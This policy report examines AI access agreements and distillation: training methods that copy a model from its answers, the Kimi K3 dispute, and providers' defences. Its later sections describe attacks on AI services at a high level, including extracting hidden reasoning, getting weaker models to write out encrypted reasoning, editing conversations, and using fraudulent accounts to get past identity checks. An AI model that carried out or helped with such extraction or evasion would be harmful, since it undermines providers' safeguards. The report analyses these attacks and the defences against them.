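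Whether 13 months is long enough depends on the danger. If the worry is that Astra can find flaws in today's software, defenders could use the delay to find and repair many of them first. But a repair helps only once users have installed it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. For a danger that defenders can't fix, such as help with making a weapon, the delay only postpones the harm.

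A fixed ceiling avoids handing over Astra, and the recipient keeps the benefits of the models it already has. A model that can summarise a patient's notes in 2026 can still do it in 2028, and much more cheaply if costs keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found. But each year the recipient misses more of the new uses that frontier models allow, and its businesses fall further behind competitors abroad. A government that accepted the ceiling willingly in 2026 might well want to leave the agreement by 2028.

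The capability level is also hard to define in an agreement. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5's score runs from about 146 to 158, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, a clearly stronger model. A model can also have a dangerous skill that its average score over many tests doesn't reveal.

Open-weight models reduce the benefit of both designs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the same index. So by September 2026, neither design would offer the recipient much capability that it couldn't already download, though the recipient might still want the compute to run the model.

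While the frontier keeps rising, delayed access to frontier models offers a recipient something new only if the delay is shorter than the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That lag is currently about four to six months. A delay shorter than that would give the recipient Astra's level of capability by early 2027. If a single index measures both benefit and capability, any change in the delay that increases the recipient's benefit also increases its capability.

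The supplier's best option is to set different limits for different capabilities. Kimi K3 can apparently do a lot of profitable coding work while remaining well behind the frontier at attacking software, so usefulness and danger don't increase at the same rate. A supplier could use a short rolling delay for general capability and a fixed ceiling for cyber and weapons-related skills, and test each model against the ceiling before sharing it. Recipients would get newer models for most purposes but lose much of the benefit for cyber defence.

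This combination works only if a developer can limit the dangerous skills without damaging the useful ones. AISI couldn't tell whether the models that stalled in its simulated networks lacked cyber skill or the general ability to plan and carry out a long task. If they lacked the general ability, limiting a model's ability to carry out autonomous cyberattacks would also make it worse at the long software projects that customers pay most for.

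## How much capability passes to a model trained on another model's answers?

Even if a supplier withholds a model's most dangerous skills, customers can still train other models on its ordinary answers, a process called distillation. Distillation works best for narrow skills that a written answer shows in full, such as solving a mathematics problem, and less well for broad knowledge and long tasks. The best available estimate is that it lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. That saving matters a great deal to a developer already close to the frontier and much less to one far behind.

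### How a student learns from a teacher's text

In the simplest method, the developer collects perhaps a few hundred thousand prompts of the kind it wants the student to handle. It sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the reply. It then trains the student to assign a higher probability to those replies.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability that the student would have written exactly that reply. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, give the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as:

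L(θ) = −E[log q<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply, θ is the student's weights, and q<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to that reply. E is the average over all saved pairs.

Suppose a teacher's reply has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The whole reply has a probability of 0.04 and a loss of about 3.2. If training raises the last probability to 0.6, the reply's probability rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to about 1.4. The loss has the most room to fall on tokens to which the student gave low probabilities.

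A developer that holds the teacher's weights can learn more from each prompt than an API customer who receives only text. The developer can read the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, for instance 60% for one and 30% for another, and train the student to match these probabilities. The customer sees only the word that the teacher picked. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that "knowledge distillation" originally meant matching the probabilities, which commercial APIs don't reveal. He describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. A supplier that keeps its weights private therefore prevents customers from training a student on the teacher's full probabilities, but they can still train one on its text.

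Training a student model only on a teacher model's text has two weaknesses, according to Chen and colleagues. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own tendencies to avoid. It is also trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. One early error can then lead to others, which does the most harm in long tasks.

### From copied style to copied skill

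Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to imitate a teacher model copied its style more than its ability. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same tendency. The researchers trained five small open models on 200,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, then had GPT-4o grade these models' answers on a scale where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own.

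Plain imitation raised the score of the largest student, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), from 50.0 to 50.6 on prompts like those it had trained on. On a different set of instructions, its score fell from 49.1 to 48.2. Its answers were worse than those of a student trained by a better method, even though they shared more phrases with the teacher's.

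Distillation from reasoning models has worked much better. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on text generated by its R1 model. Epoch AI lists their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Parameters active for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
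| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student kept 91% of its teacher's score on AIME, 97% on MATH and 87% on GPQA. The smallest student still did well on MATH but got barely a third of the GPQA questions right, where random guessing among four options would score about 25%. How much a student appears to have learned depends heavily on which test its developer reports.

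These scores overstate what an outsider could copy through an API. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models at its own expense, so they had some of the measured ability before DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers. DeepSeek was also copying its own model and could use all of R1's written reasoning, which many commercial services hide.

### Using the teacher to correct the student's own attempts

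Newer methods use the teacher's text to judge or guide the student's own attempts. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Chi and colleagues introduced in November 2025, adds a second model, the discriminator. The student writes several answers to a prompt, and the discriminator scores each one on how closely it resembles the teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error on a reward, then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

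The discriminator's loss is −log σ(D(y) − D(ŷ)), where D is its score, y is the teacher's answer, ŷ is the student's, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the discriminator gets better at telling the two answers apart. The discriminator has to keep learning throughout training. When Chi and colleagues froze it, after about 300 steps the student began writing very long answers that scored well but looked nothing like the teacher's.

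The 14B student trained with GAD scored 52.1, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. This is weak evidence that a small model caught up with a frontier one, because the student had started only 1.7 points behind and the test consisted of everyday chat requests, which barely distinguish strong models from middling ones. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score, which may have inflated the results. People comparing the answers preferred GAD's to those from plain imitation in most cases, so GAD probably does improve on the older method.

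GAD is also fragile. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that the discriminator only has to separate the teacher's answers from the student's. For any given average score, its loss is lowest when all the student's attempts score the same, but then the student can't learn which attempt was better. In one full training run, about 8.5% of the groups of attempts had nearly identical scores. Correcting the discriminator's training cut this to under 2%.

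SODA, a method from Chen and colleagues (April 2026), doesn't use a discriminator. It records the student's answers once, before training, and pairs each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Training then makes the teacher's answer more likely and the student's old one less likely. SODA equalled or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on eight Nvidia H100 chips took about four hours with SODA, compared with about 40 hours for GAD.

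SODA assumes that the teacher's answer is always better than the student's, which is a safe assumption when the student is small. Chen and colleagues expect the assumption to weaken for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, because the students' answers start to rival the teacher's. A supplier would worry most about developers close to the frontier, but they would get less from this method than a company building a small chatbot.

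Results are more modest for longer work than for chat, which is an easy test. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that include coding, web design and automated research. While working, the student could ask, in its own words, for advice from a stronger model. The researchers kept the transcripts of attempts that succeeded with advice, then had the student try the same tasks alone. A copy of the student that was given the successful transcript rated every token of the unaided attempt, and training moved the student towards the tokens this copy rated higher.

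On 640 test tasks, with no adviser available, the student's average score rose from 45.3 to 59.8. The adviser, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 80.7, so training closed about 40% of the gap. In coding, the student rose from 27.3 to 36.7 and the adviser scored 78.1, so training closed less than a fifth of the gap. GAD averaged only 48.9 on the same 640 tasks.

Much of the improvement may have come from practice. An earlier method from the same group, which rewards the student for completed tasks and uses no adviser, reached 54.2. On that comparison, the adviser accounts for roughly 5.6 of the 14.5 points gained. But the content of the advice mattered, because the score fell to 54.6 when Luo and colleagues replaced it with replies from unrelated tasks. The student also improved by about five points on each of two outside tests of software and command-line work. Luo and colleagues tried only one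 adviser and no student larger than 9 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence of what would happen if a company tried to copy a frontier model into a very large one.

### How much compute does it save?

In April 2026, Epoch AI used results like these to estimate how much compute distillation saves, and called the evidence patchy. It estimated that the R1 students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not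 tenfold.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes each unit three times as productive, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. If distillation makes each unit five times as productive, the gap shrinks to twofold. The follower is still behind, but good engineering or more chips might make up the difference. For a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute, the same gains would leave a gap of 20- to 33-fold.

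The saving varies, although this arithmetic uses a single number for it. Epoch AI thinks it can be much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow capability. This is the most worrying part of the estimate for a supplier, because a government might want a model that is good at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else.

The training text is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Lambert estimates that Moonshot AI and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026. He thinks that amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that a developer needs skilled researchers to make use of it, because a teacher model's text sometimes makes the student model worse for reasons nobody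 predicted.

### What a teacher's answers don't carry

Broad knowledge transfers poorly because an answer contains only the facts that the question called for. A developer can ask for 100,000 worked equations and expect the student to learn the method. But to teach the student the history of every town or the side effects of every drug, the developer would have to ask about each one, and a small student may not have room to store the answers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad set of abilities.

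Skills that a model learned through reinforcement learning are also hard to copy. Lambert points out in Interconnects that most of the compute in this training goes to generating the student model's own attempts, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. A trailing developer with millions of saved Claude answers still has to build the practice tasks, automatic checks and computing clusters to train its own model.

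The saved answers help this kind of training get started. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries and makes eight attempts at each problem, it succeeds at least once on fewer than 1% of them, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. If a teacher model's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, it succeeds at least once on 57%. But a developer can get past this stage without a teacher model. DeepSeek's original work on R1 included a model that learned to reason by trial and error alone, though it learned less efficiently and developed some odd habits. A developer could also pay mathematicians and programmers to write worked solutions, as American AI companies do. Cutting off a rival's access would make its progress slower and more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

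A student also can't copy advances that its teacher hasn't made. The newsletter AI Under Heaven relays reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any outside model. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that by copying Claude, ByteDance could at best keep narrowing the gap and would find it hard to overtake. The Information reported that the motive was instead to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, so the new order may have changed less than it appears to.

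Zhang's argument holds for developers that only copy another model, but few do only that. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. A student model that also learns from fresh data and its own reinforcement learning can surpass an older teacher. Distillation may also help a trailing developer overtake the leader later by bringing it close enough to try.

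### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training.

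Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day. The Chinese government denied the claim and insisted that China's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

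Some public evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude's text. Users circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Distillation would produce this habit, but a model could also pick it up from the many Claude conversations posted online. Even if Moonshot collected Claude's text deliberately, the habit doesn't show which version of Claude K3 learned from or how much capability it gained. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, which could be stronger evidence, but the remarks TAG24 quotes don't mention K3.

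The timing makes Fable an unlikely source for most of K3's ability. Hamit reports that some industry experts doubted the claim because the two launches were close together, and the US government's order had taken Fable 5 offline for part of that time. Training a model of K3's size from scratch probably takes months, but a final round of training on a few billion tokens of Fable's answers could fit into weeks. Earlier Claude models could also have supplied text long before that. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that the campaign targeted coding, data analysis and tool use, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

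NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* describes another accusation Anthropic made in September. Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and probably trained on them. Moonshot declined to comment. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Anthropic has account records that outsiders can't see, but it also competes with Moonshot and wants Congress to outlaw the practice.

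K3's benchmark scores can't show how much of its capability came from Claude, because the same scores could have several explanations. Moonshot could have copied Claude's answers, made its own improvements, drawn on published research, tuned K3 to well-known tests, or had more computing power than outsiders realised. The White House's two allegations weaken each other here, since the more GB300 chips Moonshot had for training, the less of K3's performance distillation needs to explain. K3's published weights can't answer the question either, because they contain no record of the training data. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's text and compare the results, which only Moonshot could do.

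### How common the practice is in China

Moonshot is accused of covert collection, but Chinese researchers have described a good deal of distillation openly. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Some companies now sell software that automates it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

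Training a model on another model's answers can take only a small amount of text. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, another group used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to write such plans.

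Many of these projects seem to offer the benefits that an access agreement would promise. Many countries want models that work in more languages or are small enough to run cheaply in a factory. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation for manufacturing for these reasons, and Reuters found no documents that told companies to distil American models. A supplier that banned all training on its model's answers would block this work along with attempts to build a rival.

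The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better. A several-fold saving is large, but a follower that relied on that saving alone would still be well short of the frontier, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of it.

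### Dangerous skills and safeguards

Much less is known about whether dangerous skills pass from teacher to student. The experiments above measured chat, mathematics, science and software work, and none set out to measure hacking or weapons knowledge. AI Under Heaven describes cyber capability as the real danger of distillation but does not measure how much of it a student gains.

There are reasons to expect some dangerous capability to transfer. Answers about repairing software also teach a student model how software breaks, even if the teacher refuses every request to attack a network. The student model that Luo and colleagues trained improved at command-line work, which attackers also need. The ability to carry out long attacks should be harder to copy, because it depends on recovering from mistakes over many steps. Kimi K3 is strong at coding and relatively weak at offensive cyber tasks,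 which fits this expectation. A simpler possible explanation is that Claude refused the dangerous requests, so Moonshot had no answers of that kind to copy.

Safeguards transfer only if the student's developer wants them to. The student learns to reproduce whatever text the developer saved, so it learns to refuse only if the developer keeps refusals in that text. According to Anthropic's account, which Lambert quotes, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions. If that is accurate, DeepSeek was using an American model to train its own model to follow Chinese censorship rules.

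## Can a provider stop customers from copying a model they can only query?

Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't prevent it as long as they sell useful answers. The best recent evidence suggests that providers' defences have slowed at least two Chinese developers. But those developers can switch to a strong model with weaker protection, so one careful provider can't solve the problem.

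### What the providers have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

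Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has the largest figures. It accuses seven developers and gives counts for five, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
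| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract "protected reasoning", the working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

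The companies making these allegations compete with the accused, and SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. The US government has endorsed the general accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

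Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government rejects the accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI.

Anthropic's September account also gives little support to the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the attempts on Fable it describes were by Zhipu. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

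### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. If identity and location checks worked perfectly, a provider could refuse its rivals and serve everyone else normally.

Chinese users buy access through intermediaries that disguise where requests come from. Lawfare describes a grey market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI developers. These customers would keep the intermediaries in business even if none of them distilled a model. Some intermediaries forge identity documents, and some recruit real people to pass identity checks.

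Banning accounts one at a time has had little lasting effect. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It also requires proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

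Honest customers pay for this with paperwork and delays, and those in unsupported countries lose the service altogether.

### Limiting volume

A provider can cap the number of requests each customer may send, on the theory that training a student model takes far more answers than ordinary use. Such caps do little against the reported campaigns, which spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. A cap might catch accounts like Alibaba's, but it would also catch many ordinary businesses, and no usable cap would catch accounts like Moonshot's.

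A developer may not need many outputs to copy a model. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on outputs from OpenAI's o1 used 10,750 examples, which a developer could collect in a week with a few hundred ordinary accounts.

### Recognising collection

Because each account can look normal, providers search for patterns across many of them. One request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts as a sign that someone is collecting Claude's outputs to copy the model. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for users who score a model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

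Developers testing a chatbot before launch do some of the same things as people trying to copy a model, so detection can also block legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't report how often its classifiers (models that label suspicious requests) make this mistake, or what share of copying attempts they miss.

Telling customers about a safeguard can also weaken it. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched in June with hidden safeguards against distillation, so users couldn't tell why an answer had changed. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and began visibly switching suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. This lets honest users see which model answered them, but it also shows people who are collecting answers to copy the model. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that people can probe visible safeguards, whereas hidden ones could target requests narrowly, with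 very few false positives.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is especially useful for training a copy because it shows each step towards an answer. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes transcripts less useful to a rival. The change also makes it harder for honest customers to find the mistake behind a wrong answer.

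Hiding the reasoning works only if the model keeps it hidden every time. Anthropic describes a developer that tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude resisted the vast majority, but some worked, and the developer used those in a larger campaign. Resisting most techniques therefore gives a provider little protection, because a developer can repeat whichever ones worked.

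Researchers have tested this defence independently. OpenAI sends hidden reasoning to the customer's software encrypted, so the software can return it when the conversation continues. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper from August 2026, shows that weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would write out the encrypted reasoning of those companies' stronger models. The researchers ran the test in early July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the same attacks no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. So providers can fix a particular vulnerability within weeks, though they may learn of it only after someone has used it.

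Anthropic has since added "preserved thinking", which stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this applies on Fable 5.1 only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, but will apply to all accounts on later models. Exempting older accounts is easier on existing customers but leaves those accounts less protected against this kind of editing. Anthropic warns that legitimate software may need adjustment if it shortens long conversations or changes tools partway through.

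Newer models also come with less privacy. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that Fable 5.2 normally requires 30 days of data retention, which may rule it out for hospitals or ministries that can't let a supplier keep their records.

### Altering or marking the answers

A provider can try to make its model's text less useful for training a copy while keeping it useful to read. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the provider's model, called the teacher, picks its next word. The method uses a stand-in for the copy, called the student, to estimate which words would harm a student's training, then makes the teacher somewhat more likely to choose them. Students trained on the altered text did significantly worse, while the teacher lost little accuracy. But the experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and stronger protection reduced the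 teacher's accuracy further. It isn't clear that a commercial provider could do the same across every language and subject.

Developers may also notice the change and go elsewhere. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the US agencies found the accused companies checked whether providers had altered their models' behaviour to hinder extraction.

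A provider can also mark its text by slightly favouring certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern it can later look for in a model it suspects was trained on its answers. The mark could supply the evidence missing from the dispute over Kimi K3, though it doesn't prevent copying. The pattern becomes harder to find if the copying developer rewrites the answers before training, as developers often do to clean up their data.

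### Withholding the strongest model

Withholding access to a model is the most reliable defence available, because developers can't distil a model they can't reach. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public, though it might have missed some. This defence also hurts honest customers the most, because they lose the model altogether.

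A provider can instead release the model and block its most dangerous skills. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

Blocking answers on a subject may not keep a student model from learning it, though. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no method or figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is. If it is large, a provider that offered a strong reasoning model with the dangerous topics removed would still pass on some of the dangerous capability.

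### Why some copying gets through

Every customer collects potential training data by using the service. A provider can limit how many answers a rival collects and how much reasoning each one shows, but answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful for training another model.

The person querying a model may not intend to copy it. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services through which real users accessed Claude. Scrutinizing the requests would not have revealed anything suspicious, because the users wanted the answers for themselves.

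Providers have had more success against a different leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. That layer turns the model's internal state, a list of perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 numbers, into a score for each of the thousands of tokens it might write next. The API revealed enough for the researchers to reconstruct these scores. By comparing them across many queries, they worked out the length of the internal list and then recovered the layer, up to a change of coordinates. The layer was a tiny part of each model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. They could do so with little disruption because few customers needed such detailed scores, but they can't withhold the answers, which every customer needs.

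### Have the defences slowed anyone down?

The strongest evidence that providers have hindered copying is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to get.

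The report relies on unnamed sources, and "partly" could mean anything from a week to most of the delay. GLM-5.5 is also very large, at roughly 3 trillion parameters, so ordinary engineering trouble could have delayed it. The new US rule on overseas computing took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the original delay, though it may well push the release into 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power would. The measures interfere with post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so with the smaller updates between flagship models. Moonshot's reported problem fits this account, but Z.ai still released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

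The slowdown might not last. According to the newsletter Interconnected, developers distil mainly because China lacks companies that sell high-quality training data, and such companies would appear if demand grew. Until then, independent developers such as Moonshot would suffer most, because developers inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. The economic argument is sound, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those large companies, of the biggest distillation campaign it has measured. If that accusation is right, a company with plenty of its own data can still be tempted to distil.

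### The least protected provider

Moonshot's reported switch shows the limits of what one provider can do, because the defence changed which model Moonshot copied. Anthropic describes the same behaviour at Zhipu, whose employees gave up on Fable and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

A provider's defences therefore deny rivals only the difference between its own model and the best one they can still distil. Good defences on Anthropic's model deny rivals a lot if it is far ahead of every alternative, but almost nothing if Google has an equally good model with weaker protection. (Google's models may also have attracted Moonshot by improving, which Reuters' source mentions too.) The weak point can even be within a company's own range of products. OpenAI says it still has to bring partner-hosted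 versions of its models up to the standard of its own services.

API defences can't stop anyone from privately distilling an open-weight model. American developers reportedly do this too. Tom's Hardware relays a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The best open-weight models are about four to six months behind the frontier, so even perfect defences on every closed model would protect only those months of progress.

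Companies that supply models under an access agreement would therefore need a common standard for protecting them from copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation this spring, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. That helps them spot the same intermediary on several platforms, but it doesn't oblige any of them to protect its models as well as the others do.

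### Is distillation theft?

American law offers providers less help than the word "theft" suggests. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains why the main kinds of intellectual property fit badly:

- Copyright protects human authorship, and a model's answers usually have no human author. Distillation doesn't copy the model's software either.
- A patent protects a particular invention, and a student can imitate the answers without using the invention that produced them.
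- A trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can see ordinary answers.

Distillation usually breaks the provider's terms of service, but that alone seldom violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that liability under that law depends on whether people were allowed into a system, not why they used it. Sokhansanj sees a better case against developers that use false accounts to return after a provider has cut them off, because getting the answers that way would be illegal even if training on them isn't.

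Part of Sokhansanj's argument is now out of date. He wrote in July that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so. He also doubted how much distillation mattered, because DeepSeek had built strong models with only 150,000 reported exchanges. Anthropic has since reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks.

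The US government has so far done more to condemn distillation than to punish it. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation campaigns (quoted in CNAS, 2026). As of mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

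The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would make sanctions more likely. Its draft required the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider blacklisting them or using emergency economic powers against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April without opposition. It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

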